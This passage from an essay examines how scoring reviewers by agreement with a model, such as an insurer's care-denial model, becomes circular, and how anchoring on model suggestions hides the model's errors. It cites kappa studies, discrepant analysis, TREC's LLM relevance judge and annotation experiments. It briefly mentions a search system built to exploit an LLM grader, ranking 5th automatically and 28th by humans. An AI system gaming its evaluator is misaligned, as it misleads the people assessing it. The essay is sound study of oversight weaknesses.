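| Weak reviewer, copying half | 85% | 87% | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Copier | 90% | 100% | 1 | 1 |
| X | 100% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| Y | 80% | 90% | 0.80 | 0.71 |

The weak reviewer who copies half the time also overtakes the expert when denials are rare.

Rare outcomes can also lower kappa in real data. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) describes two vets who examined 60 dogs for fitness to breed. On the left eyes they agreed 53 times, or 88%, but only one of those agreements was a "no". Kappa was 0.18, which is slight or poor on most scales. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the 53 agreements were split almost evenly between "yes" and "no", kappa rose to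 0.77. One proposed remedy, the prevalence- and bias-adjusted kappa, is always twice the agreement rate minus one. It removes the distortion from rare outcomes, but it ranks reviewers in the same order as the plain agreement score.

Kappa behaves oddly partly because it treats agreement on a common answer as likely luck. *Interrater Reliability Estimation via Maximum Likelihood for Gwet's Chance Agreement Model* explains that if two people both approve most claims because most claims deserve approval, kappa cannot account for their expertise. The FDA's warning that two tests can agree and both be wrong also applies to kappa. In the FDA's worked example, two tests agree on 211 of 220 patients, but both are wrong on 7 of those 211.

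The FDA recommends calculating agreement separately for the cases that the comparison method called positive and those it called negative. When denials are rare, this would show the insurer's managers that X accepts half of the model's 180 denials while Y accepts 94% of them. They would learn that X is much more inclined to turn denials into approvals, but not that X was right to do so.

Kappa can help detect copying if someone has the right answers. Geirhos and colleagues calculate it from whether each judge was right or wrong on a case, ignoring which answer they gave. An expert whose errors are independent of the model's then gets 0, however accurate they are, while the weak reviewer who copies half the time gets 0.41. Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, prove that this version equals the share of copied cases when the two judges are equally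 accurate. Otherwise, it equals that share multiplied by a correction for the difference in accuracy, here about 0.82. Even with 400 cases, the uncertainty range can be about 0.2 wide. The insurer's managers could not calculate this version because they lack the panel's answers.

### When hard cases are hard for everyone

The formulas for X and Y assume that each case has two possible answers. If reviewers choose between five, ten and twenty days of care, for example, they can correctly reject the model's answer and still choose a wrong one. The agreement score is still one minus the override rate. The blind-review formula changes slightly, because two judges can both be wrong and still disagree. For the expert, this affects at most the 3 claims that both the expert and the model got wrong.

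A more doubtful assumption is that the reviewer's mistakes are independent of the model's when the reviewer isn't copying. Both may get a claim wrong because it has a missing page or an unusual diagnosis. The number of mismatches is the reviewer's errors plus the model's errors, minus twice the number of errors they share. For the expert that is 30 + 100 − (2 × 3) = 124. If all 30 of the expert's errors fell on claims that the model also got wrong, there would be only 70 mismatches, and the score would rise from 87.6% to 93% with no change in the expert's accuracy.

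Overlapping errors can also reverse the ranking in blind review. The weak reviewer makes 200 errors. If those included all 100 of the model's errors, the reviewer would disagree with the model on only the other 100 and score 90%, higher than an expert whose errors are independent of the model's. This weak reviewer would have the same record as Y without having copied anything. So agreement ranks blind reviewers reliably only if their errors overlap with the model's to a similar degree.

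Medical researchers face this problem when they compare one imperfect test with another. *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics* explains that errors in the reference data often make a test look worse than it is if they are independent of the test's own errors, while strongly correlated errors make it look better. *A Meta-Analysis of Typhoid Diagnostic Accuracy Studies* gives a hypothetical example in which a test detects 80% of true cases. Measured against a second test that misses half of them, it still appears to detect 80% if the two tests' errors are independent. If the two tests' results have a correlation of 0.4 among sick people, it appears to detect 96%.

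The overlap between people's errors and a model's has to be measured for each task. In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues found that people and image-recognition networks shared errors on line drawings little more often than chance would predict, though the networks shared many errors with one another. Those networks are old, and a current language model may share more of people's errors because it learned from their writing.

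Without the right answers, the insurer would find it hard to tell overlapping errors from copying. An expert who judges every claim alone but shares all 30 errors with the model scores 93% and is 97% accurate. An expert with independent errors who copies the model's answers on half the claims scores 93.8% and is 93.5% accurate. The second expert scores slightly higher despite making more than twice as many mistakes.

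## What makes the measure circular, and when it is not

Without a panel of doctors, the insurer's managers might look to the overrides for reassurance. Trained reviewers check every recommendation and rarely change one, so the model seems sound. If the model is sound, a reviewer who often changes its recommendations seems careless. Each inference is plausible alone, but together they can form a circle:

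1. The organisation judges reviewers by how often they match the model.
2. The organisation judges the model to be sound because reviewers rarely override it.
3. Judging reviewers by their matches discourages them from overriding.
4. So a low override rate is no evidence that the model is sound, and a high agreement score is no evidence that the reviewer is good.

### Testing the premises

The first premise is true when managers act on the score alone. It is less true when someone examines the mismatches first, as the car-advertisement team did before removing anyone.

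The second premise is the most likely to be false, because an organisation may have tested its model against something else before adopting it. Few managers would write down that they trust a model because their staff go along with it, but it is easy to slip into thinking this way. A manager reporting on a model in its third year of use will have a chart of override rates, but probably no recent verdict from an independent panel.

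The third premise is a matter of degree. Amber Lynch's account of losing her job at naviHealth suggests that the pressure can be strong, but reviewers elsewhere may barely notice their scores. The conclusion depends on how strong the pressure is, because a low override rate is evidence that a model is good only if reviewers would have overridden a worse model more often.

Suppose that reviewers change 80% of wrong recommendations and 5% of right ones when nobody scores them. They would override 12.5% of recommendations from a model that is 90% accurate and 27.5% from one that is 70% accurate, a difference a manager would notice. Once the insurer starts scoring them, they change only 10% of wrong recommendations and 1% of right ones, so the override rates fall to 1.9% and 3.7%. If the insurer replaced the better model with the worse one in the month it introduced the score, overrides would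 fall from 12.5% to 3.7% even though the model's error rate had tripled.

Step 4 is therefore slightly too strong. The override rates of 1.9% and 3.7% still differ, and a manager who knew how much the score had reduced overriding could use them to tell the models apart. But to learn that, the manager would need to know which recommendations were wrong. Step 4 is true only when reviewers copy every recommendation, because the override rate is then zero whatever the model does.

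The argument doesn't show that the model or the reviewers are bad. Both may be excellent, but these two numbers cannot establish it.

### What other fields call the fault

Medical researchers would call step 2 incorporation bias, which arises when a test's result forms part of the standard for judging that test. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* gives the example of an imaginary study of whether a hand X-ray can predict which broken fingers need surgery. The researchers check the X-ray against whether the surgeon operated, but the surgeon looked at the X-ray before deciding. The X-ray will therefore seem to predict well partly because surgeons acted on it. A reviewer who approves a recommendation after reading it is in the same position as the surgeon, so the approval is not independent proof that the recommendation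 was right.

This mistake occurs in real studies. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes one that assessed how well scans detect faulty shunts, the tubes that drain fluid from the brain, by comparing the scans with the clinicians' decision to operate. *Diagnostic accuracy of tongue diagnosis for stroke syndrome differentiation* reviews research on tongue signs that practitioners of traditional Chinese medicine use to classify strokes. The definitions of the stroke types included the tongue signs being tested, or did not clearly exclude them, and the review concludes that no statistical adjustment can make the definitions independent of the signs.

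Blind review prevents incorporation bias, but two judges who rely on the same information can still miss the same things. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis* (Alkhattab and Bokhary, 2026) examined 44 studies of AI that looks for inflammation around the roots of teeth. In 34 of them, the reference standard was either unclear or a person's reading of the same image the AI had read. The paper found no sign that the AI's answers had influenced those people, but neither a person nor an AI can see a lesion that doesn't show up on the X-ray.

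One family of products detected 92.3% of lesions when judged against two people reading the same X-rays, and 47.9% when judged against specialists reading three-dimensional scans blind. The two evaluations also differed in size and in their patients, so the standard may not explain the whole gap. The insurer's panel has the same weakness as the two X-ray readers if it reads only the file that the model read. If a page is missing from that file, a phone call to the physiotherapist might reveal an error that careful reading would not.

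Hiding a test from the people who set the standard can also make the standard less accurate. According to the protocol for *METRIC (MREnterography or ulTRasound in Crohn's disease)*, a study of bowel scans, a panel that doesn't see the scans may misdiagnose patients. A panel can give its opinion first and then see the scans, but according to the protocol this would be too slow for a study of METRIC's size.

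Personnel psychologists call a similar fault criterion contamination. Their "criterion" is the measure of job performance they use to check whether a hiring test works. Suppose a company gives its best sales leads to the recruits who did well on an aptitude test, and a year later finds that those recruits sold the most. The sales figures partly reflect the test scores, so they are weak evidence of whether the test predicts talent. AT&T avoided this problem in a study of its managers that began in 1956 by withholding the assessment results from the people who decided on promotions.

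Philosophers call the general form of this problem epistemic circularity, which means defending the reliability of a source with premises that come from that source. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* explains how William Alston, who gave the term this meaning, applied it to the senses. It is circular to argue that perception is reliable because many things people perceived were true, since the only way to check those things is to perceive them again. Alston thought that this argument could still justify its conclusion if perception is in fact reliable. But he also thought that it offers "a stone instead of bread", because a crystal-ball gazer could argue the same way, so the argument doesn't help us tell which sources deserve trust.

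Jonathan Vogel's example of Roxanne, published in 2000, is closer to the insurer's situation. Roxanne has never tested whether her car's fuel gauge is accurate. When it reads "full", she concludes that the tank is full and counts this as a success for the gauge. After many such successes, she decides that the gauge is reliable. Her gauge is in fact very good, but a broken one would have produced the same perfect record. An insurer does the same thing when it counts copied approvals as confirmations of its model.

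It is hard to say which rule Roxanne has broken. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that knowledge of this kind is too easy to get unless a source can give us knowledge only when we know it is reliable. A stricter version requires us to know this first. But then we need a second source to check the first, a third to check the second, and so on until we run out of sources. Philosophers have not agreed on how to solve this problem for perception or memory. The insurer has less of an excuse because it can hire a panel, just as Roxanne can check her tank with a dipstick.

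In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes someone who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. A reviewer who always copies the model's answer adds no more evidence than another copy of the paper would. A reviewer who copies it in half the cases judges the other half independently, but the insurer can't tell which cases those are.

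### Closed circles and borrowed authority

Whether an agreement score is circular depends largely on why the model is treated as the standard. The score is circular when an organisation trains a model on its reviewers' decisions and then grades the same reviewers against it. Suppose the insurer's reviewers have long refused extra days to patients who live with a relative, assuming the relative can help. The model learns this habit. A new reviewer phones a patient's home, finds that the relative is 88 and cannot lift anyone, approves the extra days and loses a mark. The insurer cannot tell from its figures that the habit is a mistake, because they all come from people who share it or from a model that learned it from them.

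A model trained on many reviewers' judgments can still be useful. One person's mistakes have little effect on it, so a reviewer who rarely agrees with it may well be careless. But comparing reviewers with the model cannot reveal an error that most of them make.

A 2026 study by the law firm Redgrave shows how misleading a circular measure can be. In a US lawsuit, each side must hand over the documents that meet the other side's request, which lawyers call responsive. Redgrave had 24 reviewers search 45,004 documents from a public archive on the opioid maker Mallinckrodt, using software that learned from their decisions. Cimplifi reports in *Supporting a Data Driven Look at AI Accuracy in Document Review* (2026) that it supplied the reviewers and that they did not know they were in a study. A separate expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents blind.

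The team checked its own work by sampling the documents it had set aside, and estimated that it had found 100% of the responsive ones. The expert's sample put the figure at 64%. Cameron explains in *Gen AI TAR* why the check failed. When a reviewer wrongly rejected a responsive document, that document became a training example, so the software learned from the mistake and the standard check could not detect it. The study's researchers attribute the 64% to this particular team and set-up, so it is not typical of such reviews. But the check would have misled the team whatever the true figure was, and the problem was revealed only by a judgement from outside the training loop.

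An organisation relies on borrowed authority when it grades reviewers with a model that someone has already checked against real outcomes or an independent panel. This is not circular at the start, because the evidence for the model doesn't come from the reviewers it grades. Similarly, the FDA accepts that in rare cases a company may be able to estimate a new diagnostic test's accuracy by comparing it with another test instead of a reference standard, if earlier studies have firmly established the other test's accuracy in similar patients.

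The outcomes must also be independent of the model. naviHealth's records of past stays would not qualify, since many patients presumably left because payment stopped near the day the model projected.

Even a well-run check of the model's accuracy goes out of date as the cases change. Suppose a trial showed that the insurer's model was 90% accurate. Hospitals then start sending sicker patients to rehabilitation, and its accuracy falls to 80%, but nobody repeats the trial. The expert who judges blind is still right on 97% of claims, yet the expert's agreement score falls from 87.6% to 78.2%. Managers who still believe the model is 90% accurate would calculate from this score that the expert is only about 85% accurate, and would blame the expert for the model's decline. The score is then circular, because the managers' only recent evidence about the model would be the overrides, which they have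 been treating as reviewers' mistakes.

The model may change as well. Abou Mrad and colleagues point out that a vendor who updates an AI judge creates a new judge, even if the product keeps its name. In an audit they cite, changing only the judge's instructions raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. They suggest periodically rerunning the judge on a fixed set of cases that clinicians have labelled. This would reveal a change in the model, but finding out how well it handles new kinds of patient requires someone to judge new cases independently.

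### Rechecking only the disagreements

An organisation that accepts all this might have an expert recheck every override before marking a reviewer down. Medical researchers tried the same approach and found a serious flaw in it.

In the 1990s, laboratories were introducing DNA tests for chlamydia that could detect infections which the established method, growing the bacteria in a culture, had missed. Judged against culture, a new test lost marks for being right, as the expert does under an agreement score. Many researchers responded with discrepant analysis, which the FDA calls discrepant resolution:

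1. Run both tests on every sample.
2. Where the tests agree, accept their answer as correct.
3. Where they disagree, run a third test and accept its answer.
4. Recalculate the new test's accuracy using the amended answers.

Alula Hadgu, a statistician at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, argued from 1996 onwards that this procedure is biased in favour of the new test. Every disagreement is first counted as an error by the new test, and the third test either confirms that error or removes it from the count. Nobody rechecks the agreements, so the procedure can never add errors to the count. Even a coin toss in place of the third test would remove about half of the counted errors.

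The figures in *Prevalence of Chlamydia infection among women visiting a gynaecology outpatient department* moved in the direction Hadgu would expect. After the researchers resolved the disagreements, the share of uninfected women who tested negative on the DNA test rose from 88.6% to 93.6%, and the share of positive results that were correct rose from 71.0% to 84.3%. Some of this improvement may be real, since the original comparison test also made mistakes, but there is no way to tell how much from this method.

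The FDA says it knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy by using a third test to resolve only the disagreements between two tests, even when the third test is a true reference standard. To get an unbiased estimate, researchers must also recheck at least some of the agreements. Researchers have continued to resolve only the disagreements despite this criticism. In *Development and Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Test in a Low-Resource Setting* (2021), an evaluation of a chlamydia test in Fiji, the researchers did no further testing where the two tests agreed.

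A quality team that rechecks only overrides still misses the cases where the reviewer and the model are both wrong. Suppose the insurer's panel rechecks all 130 overrides by the weak reviewer who copies half the time, and finds that 40 were right and 90 were wrong. The reviewer now gets credit for the 40, which improves on the plain agreement score. But the team still assumes that all 870 matches are correct, although 60 of them are shared errors. It concludes that the reviewer is 91% accurate and the model 96%, when the true figures are 85% and 90%. The team gets the gap between them right but overestimates both by six points.

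This kind of recheck also doesn't remove the reward for copying. The expert who judges blind makes 27 wrong overrides and so appears 97.3% accurate, while a reviewer who copies everything has no overrides to recheck and appears perfect.

Real data show how many errors can hide among the agreements. Keeling, Chhatwal and colleagues (2021), in *Humans Against the Machines*, report on a large legal review in which software had selected documents as probably responsive and lawyers then checked them. The counts come from a correction that they published after two critics found an error in their original article. Subject experts judged a sample of 1,602 of these documents blind:

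| Lawyers' decision | Experts agreed with the lawyers | Experts disagreed with the lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Kept the software's answer (1,384) | 1,190 | 194 |
| Overrode it (218) | 161 | 57 |

A plain agreement score would have counted all 218 overrides as errors, although the experts thought 161 of them were right. Rechecking the overrides would have reduced that count to the 57 the experts thought were wrong. But it would have missed the 194 errors the lawyers made when they agreed with the software, which were more than three-quarters of their mistakes. The lawyers would have appeared 96% accurate, when by the experts' standard they were 84% accurate. The sample contained only documents the software had selected, so these figures leave out any responsive documents it wrongly rejected.

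### An expert who reconsidered in one direction

The Redgrave study also tested a generative AI tool, Relativity's aiR for Review, on the same Mallinckrodt documents. Robert Keeling, who led both this study and the 2021 one, described the results on Relativity's own blog. The task was difficult because documents had to contain evidence about whether the company had complied with federal requirements, and a mention of opioid sales was not enough. The AI found 88% of the documents that the expert had marked responsive, and the human team found 64%, but the AI also flagged more documents that the expert had not marked responsive.

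The expert then re-reviewed 151 documents he had marked not responsive and the AI had marked responsive. This time he could see the AI's reasons and the passages it cited. He changed 10 to responsive and, according to Cameron, moved another six to "borderline". In *Results Are In*, Keeling presents this as the AI helping an expert find documents he had missed.

Cameron objects that the expert took a second look only at documents that the AI had marked responsive and he had not. The expert had marked 73 documents responsive, and the AI had missed about nine of them, but nobody asked him to reconsider those nine in light of the AI's reasons. Nor did he revisit the roughly 840 documents on which he and the AI had agreed. Discrepant analysis rechecks only disagreements, and this review also left out one direction of disagreement. The second look could therefore only add documents to the responsive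 list, and only ones the AI had already marked responsive.

The headline result, that the AI found 88% of the responsive documents, avoids this problem because it is based on the expert's original blind answers. If the researchers had added his 10 changes to the answer key, that figure would have risen only to about 89%. But without any change in the AI, the share of its flags counted as correct would have risen from 29% to roughly a third.

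It is also unclear whether the 10 changes were improvements, because no second expert judged those documents independently. The expert stood by most of his answers and may have been right to change the others, so Cameron goes too far in saying that the study caught automation bias in real conditions. But Keeling has no proof that the changes were corrections either. Cameron proposes a better experiment, in which the expert reconsiders disagreements in both directions and an independent expert decides which changes were right.

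### Umpires, better models and uniform rules

Major League Baseball grades its home-plate umpires against cameras that track the ball. This scores a person by agreement with a machine, but it is not circular, because engineers can measure the cameras' error with other instruments and an umpire's calls do not affect where the cameras place the ball. If the typical error were a quarter of an inch, the league could ignore pitches that passed within half an inch of the edge of the strike zone and grade the rest with confidence.

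The rulebook ties the top and bottom of the zone to the batter's body, so someone has to decide how to convert a knee or a chest into a height. Camera measurements cannot determine where those edges should be. An umpire might reasonably dispute the decision, but that is a dispute about the rule, which the league is entitled to set. The grading would become circular if the league drew the edges wherever umpires usually called strikes and then graded the umpires against those edges.

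The measure can also avoid circularity when a model is more accurate than its reviewers. Suppose a panel has established that a model is right on 99% of claims and that a reviewer, judging blind, is right on 90%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on 108 of 1,000 claims, and the reviewer will be wrong on 99 of those. A manager who treats every disagreement as the reviewer's error will be right eleven times in twelve. With the insurer's 90% accurate model and its 97% accurate expert, the same manager would usually be wrong, because the expert is right in 97 of their 124 disagreements. So the manager needs to know who is more accurate, and can't learn that from the override rate.

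The reviewer would still lose a mark on each of the nine claims where they correct the better model, but that is a separate fault from circularity.

An agency that wants uniform treatment can defend the measure differently. A benefits office may care most that two people in the same situation get the same answer, and it may adopt a model's output as its rule. Agreement with the model then measures whether staff follow the rule, which is what the office wants to know. Alkhattab and Bokhary accept a similar defence in dentistry. They consider a specialist's reading an adequate standard if researchers claim only that an AI marks the same shadows on an X-ray as a specialist would, but not if they describe the result as detecting disease. Likewise, if staff followed the model in 95% of cases, the benefits office can report that figure as the rate at which they followed the rule, but not as the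 rate at which they made the right decision.

The defence also requires the model to treat like cases alike. The defence fails if the model's answer changes with the wording of an application, or if two files look identical only because they omit a relevant difference, such as one applicant living up two flights of stairs. If the office's rules allow exceptions, someone also has to check whether each override was legitimate.

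## How seeing the model's answer hides the model's errors

An organisation can count how often its reviewers' decisions match the model's, and use that count either to grade the reviewers or to check the model. When a reviewer sees the model's recommendation and copies it, the reviewer's score goes up and the model also looks more accurate.

If managers took the blind decisions of the insurer's expert as the right answers, they would conclude that the model is 87.6% accurate, slightly below the true 90%, because the expert's own mistakes count against the model. If the expert copied half of the recommendations, the model would appear 93.8% accurate. It would still make 100 errors, but the expert would correct only about 49 of them instead of 97.

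The model's errors become hidden when it recommends a wrong answer and the reviewer adopts it. The database then records a human decision that later seems to confirm the model.

A plausible suggestion can change what a careful reviewer believes, even if the reviewer isn't worried about a score. That reviewer would honestly say that they had judged the case themselves. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) found a similar effect in software. Seven of the eight language models it tested as judges shifted their ratings when shown an earlier score. In a related test, showing GPT-4.1 a wrong answer lowered its accuracy by about eight points.

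### An experiment with a blind control

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured the effect by having different people label the same texts with and without a model's suggestions. The study recruited 410 online crowd workers, who made more than 7,000 annotations. The main set of texts was 200 excerpts from recorded conversations in which New Yorkers talked about the pandemic and their vaccination decisions. For each excerpt, a worker chose whichever of 20 labels applied, such as "Employers" or "Family & Friends" as influences on health decisions.

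A control group labelled excerpts without seeing GPT-4's labels. Other workers saw them in one of three forms: a list headed "Suggested tags", the same list under a heading that named AI as the source, or labels already highlighted on the form. Five people labelled each excerpt in every condition, and a label counted as the human answer if at least three of them chose it.

When workers could not see GPT-4's suggested labels, the majority chose 40% of them, compared with 81% to 87% when workers could see them, depending on the form. Telling people that the suggestions came from an AI therefore did little to keep them from being swayed.

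The researchers then graded the models by F1 score, treating the human labels as correct. The score combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that the model found. If a model applies a label to 20 excerpts, people apply it to 25, and they overlap on 15, the F1 score is 2 × 15 ÷ (20 + 25), or 0.67. A perfect score is 1. The table gives each model's average over the 20 labels. The assisted workers saw the suggestions as a plain list.

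| Answer key | GPT-4 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Labels from people working blind | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| Labels from people who saw that model's suggestions | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Neither model had changed any of its labels. A team that tested GPT-4 against the blind key would probably have rejected it for this task, while a team that used the assisted key might have been quite pleased with it.

The gains tended to be largest where GPT-4 and the blind workers had disagreed most. GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76 on "Health Education & Support", but stayed at 0.81 on discussion of life after the pandemic. The suggestions therefore hid the most disagreement on the labels where the model most needed checking.

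Seeing GPT-4's list also changed what the data seemed to reveal about New Yorkers. Majorities of reviewers who had not seen the list found four excerpts in which someone based a health decision on data, while majorities of those who had seen it found 19. A health department relying on the higher count might have put more of its budget into publishing statistics.

### Why nobody would notice

Several checks that managers might use to detect rubber-stamping failed to reveal it here, including agreement among the workers. When workers couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions, all five chose the same label for only 8% of them, compared with 38% when the form had already highlighted them. Five people choosing the same label is normally good evidence that it fits, but workers who had all seen the same suggestion were partly agreeing with GPT-4.

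The workers who saw GPT-4's suggestions weren't rushing either. They spent an average of 66 to 79 seconds on each New York excerpt, compared with 54 seconds for the blind group, though some of the extra time may have gone on an additional question asking them to rate the suggestions. They also reported greater confidence in their answers and failed the test questions about as often as everyone else.

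A department that looked at time per case, staff confidence, consistency between reviewers and attention checks would have found nothing wrong. The shift was visible only in the comparison with workers who had not seen the model's answer.

### How far the result reaches

The experiment does not show how many of the changed labels were errors. The task was subjective, and in a preliminary test, workers without suggestions had only low to moderate agreement. The suggested labels may sometimes have reminded people of a label they had overlooked. If so, part of the rise from 0.47 to 0.79 came from a better answer key. But the score rose by 0.32 without any change in the model, so it is poor evidence of how good the model is.

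The workers were also not experts, and nobody graded them on agreement with the model. Schroeder and colleagues caution that people with specialist knowledge or with ties to the communities in the recordings might behave differently.

The models are also old. A current model would probably match workers who hadn't seen its answer more often, which would leave less room for the score to rise, but hard cases would remain. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on texts where several language models largely agreed, but 60% of the time where the models disagreed. A suggestion seems likely to influence reviewers most on texts where the models disagree, because fewer people have a firm view of their own.

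Researchers still build answer keys by correcting a model's labels. For *Legal Guidance in the Wild*, Mohseni and Spanakis (2026) wanted to train small programs to recognise when people ask a chatbot for legal help. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 2,122 conversations, and two reviewers checked its labels on 200 of them. The reviewers marked the model's choice of legal topic as correct in 94% of their judgments.

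Nobody labelled the conversations blind, so the 94% can't establish that the model was that good, though it may well have been. Mohseni and Spanakis acknowledge that seeing the labels may have anchored the reviewers. Both reviewers had backgrounds in computer science, which probably made it harder for them to dispute a plausible legal topic. The small programs had learned from GPT-5.6 Sol's labels, so any errors in those labels that survived the review could have made the programs look more accurate too.

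### Keys that favour the model behind them

An earlier experiment comes closer to showing that the shifted answers are worse. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) worked with five MIT students who had trained for two months and then spent five months annotating the grammar of English sentences. For each word, an annotator records its part of speech, which word it depends on, and how the two are related. Programs called parsers do this automatically.

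The team made three answer keys for the same 360 sentences. For one key, a student annotated each sentence from scratch and another student corrected the result. For the other two, students corrected the output of a parser, either Turbo or RBG. The correctors did not know whether a person or a program had produced the annotations. The form made them explicitly approve or correct each word, to keep them from overlooking errors.

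The team then graded both parsers against all three keys. Each score is the percentage of words for which the parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

| Answer key | Turbo | RBG |
|---|---|---|
| Made without a parser | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Corrected Turbo output | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| Corrected RBG output | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers nearly tied on the answer key that people had made without them, but each clearly won on the key that started from its own output. A company choosing between them could have found either one better, depending on which parser it had used to prepare the test.

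Each parser also scored higher on the other parser's key than on the key made without a parser. The two parsers made some of the same choices, so students who accepted them from one parser also raised the other's score. Using a different model to prepare an answer key therefore reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

Whenever the keys differed, a student who had not worked on that sentence ranked the alternatives without knowing where they came from. These judges preferred the key made without a parser in 57% to 64% of cases, so correcting a parser's output lowered the quality of the labels, though not drastically. They preferred it in 74% to 85% of cases where a corrector had approved an answer that only one parser gave. Where both parsers had given the same answer, the judges were much closer to evenly split. Some apparent shared errors may have been reasonable readings of an ambiguous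 sentence.

### Search systems that borrow from their judge

Research on search engines shows the same inflation even when there are no human reviewers for the model's answer to anchor. TREC, a long-running programme for comparing search systems, asks research teams to rank passages by relevance to a query. In 2024 it used both human assessors and Umbrela, a language-model tool, to judge relevance. Upadhyay and colleagues concluded that Umbrela could replace the assessors because both sets of judgments put the competing systems in almost the same order.

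Clarke and Dietz (2024), in *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, object that few of those systems used a similar tool. Among the top 60, Umbrela's judgments and the assessors' judgments differed on which of two systems was better in roughly 8% of pairs. To see what would happen if every system used the tool, they reordered each system's results by Umbrela's judgments and then graded them with those same judgments.

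Twelve systems now scored above 0.95 on a scale where 1 means the most relevant passages come first. The same twelve scored between 0.68 and 0.72 by the human assessors' judgments. The share of pairs on which Umbrela and the assessors disagreed rose to 18%, and among the top five systems they disagreed on about seven pairs in ten. The top-five result is weak evidence because the assessors judged only 27 queries and small differences between leading systems could be chance. The gap between 0.95 and about 0.70 is much harder to attribute to chance.

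Reordering the search results with Umbrela's judgments improved them, even by the assessors' judgments. But when Umbrela also scored the results, its mistakes raised the systems' scores. Copying the model gives the insurer's weak reviewer a similar mixture of real and apparent improvement.

*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the flaw with BM25, a standard formula that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. If researchers counted BM25's top ten documents as the relevant ones, BM25 would get a perfect score for its top ten. Nobody would accept that test, but the same flaw is easier to miss with a language model because its judgments look more like a person's.

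A system can benefit from automatic grading without having the judge's exact answers. Clarke was on a team that entered a system designed to exploit such grading by using GPT-4o to judge and rank passages. The system ranked 5th with Umbrela, the automatic grader, and 28th with the human assessors.

Upadhyay and colleagues also had people refine Umbrela's judgments, which is much the same as exposed review. The refined judgments agreed no more closely with the fully manual ones than Umbrela's unrefined judgments did. They took this to mean that the human work added little. Another possible explanation is that people who start from a tool's answer tend to keep it.

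### What experts catch and what they miss

Some experts resist wrong suggestions much better than the crowd workers seem to have. *Assessing the Impact of Automated Suggestions on Decision Making* (Levy, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) studied 18 clinicians who marked the medical terms in patients' notes and matched each one to an entry in a vocabulary of more than 400,000 concepts. In one stage, software had already marked and matched some of the terms, and the clinicians could accept, change or delete its suggestions.

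Clinicians who saw the software's suggestions changed most of the wrong ones and hardly any of the right ones. They accepted over 99% of the suggestions that were entirely correct. When the software had marked the right words but matched them to the wrong concept, the typical clinician let only 17% of the errors through. They kept 33% of the words that the software should not have marked at all.

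Clinicians who saw the software's suggestions found 58% of the terms it had not marked, while those without suggestions found 74%. The 74% is a rough figure because only three people worked without suggestions in that stage. The clinicians' own earlier results are better evidence. Those who received suggestions found about 12% fewer of the comparable terms than they had in a previous stage, when nobody had pre-marked terms, while the others improved slightly.

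The clinicians did not notice the change. One wrote that the suggestions had freed up "mental bandwidth" for the rest of the text, but found slightly fewer of the unmarked terms than before. Another reported double-checking for missing annotations, but the share of unmarked terms they found fell from 63% to 37%. The size of the drop had no clear connection with a clinician's earlier performance, so choosing the most skilled reviewers would not necessarily have prevented it.

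An omission is also harder to find in the records than a wrong answer. Suppose the insurer's model summarises the file of the patient with the broken hip and leaves out the stairs. A reviewer who checks every statement in the summary will find them all correct. The reviewer then approves the denial, and the record contains no false statement for a later auditor to find. If the insurer uses the approved summary to train its next model, that model may learn to leave out stairs too.

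Levy and colleagues also found that clinicians' vigilance depended on what they expected from the software. In an earlier stage, clinicians highlighted a term themselves and the software offered ten possible concepts. If the software usually couldn't match the term, they searched beyond the list more than 80% of the time. If the researchers had secretly removed a correct answer that the software normally offered, they searched 73% of the time. They found the right concept for 53% of those terms, compared with 76% in the other groups. Reviewers may therefore find it hardest to correct a generally reliable model when it fails on a case that looks easy.

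The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did much worse. Twenty-seven radiologists used a standard scale to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Ratings correct when the suggestion was right or wrong: higher figure | Lower figure |
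|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Reviewers rated mammograms correctly more often when the model's suggestion was correct than when it was wrong. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the right rating less than half the time when the suggestion was wrong.

Suppose the insurer's reviewers corrected wrong recommendations at these rates and never changed a right one. The 90% accurate model would then appear about 98% accurate when checked against the least experienced group's decisions, and about 95% accurate when checked against the most experienced group's. Reviewers in real departments might catch more errors, because the suggestions in this experiment were simulated and the ten correct ones at the start encouraged trust.

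The clinicians and radiologists may have performed so differently partly because the model's answers were easier for the clinicians to check. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, reports that people defer more when a system's output is harder to verify independently. A clinician can often see from the surrounding sentence that a concept is wrong, but a radiologist deciding how suspicious a shadow looks has no such quick test. The same paper cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice helped greatly and wrong advice lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

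Studies of language models in medicine have had mixed results. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggested diagnoses helped less experienced doctors but not specialists, and biased answers from the model removed much of the benefit. The strongest contrary evidence is a randomised trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, in which some doctors received a chatbot's assessment of their patients. A classification analysis could not reliably distinguish their notes from those of doctors who received no assessment.

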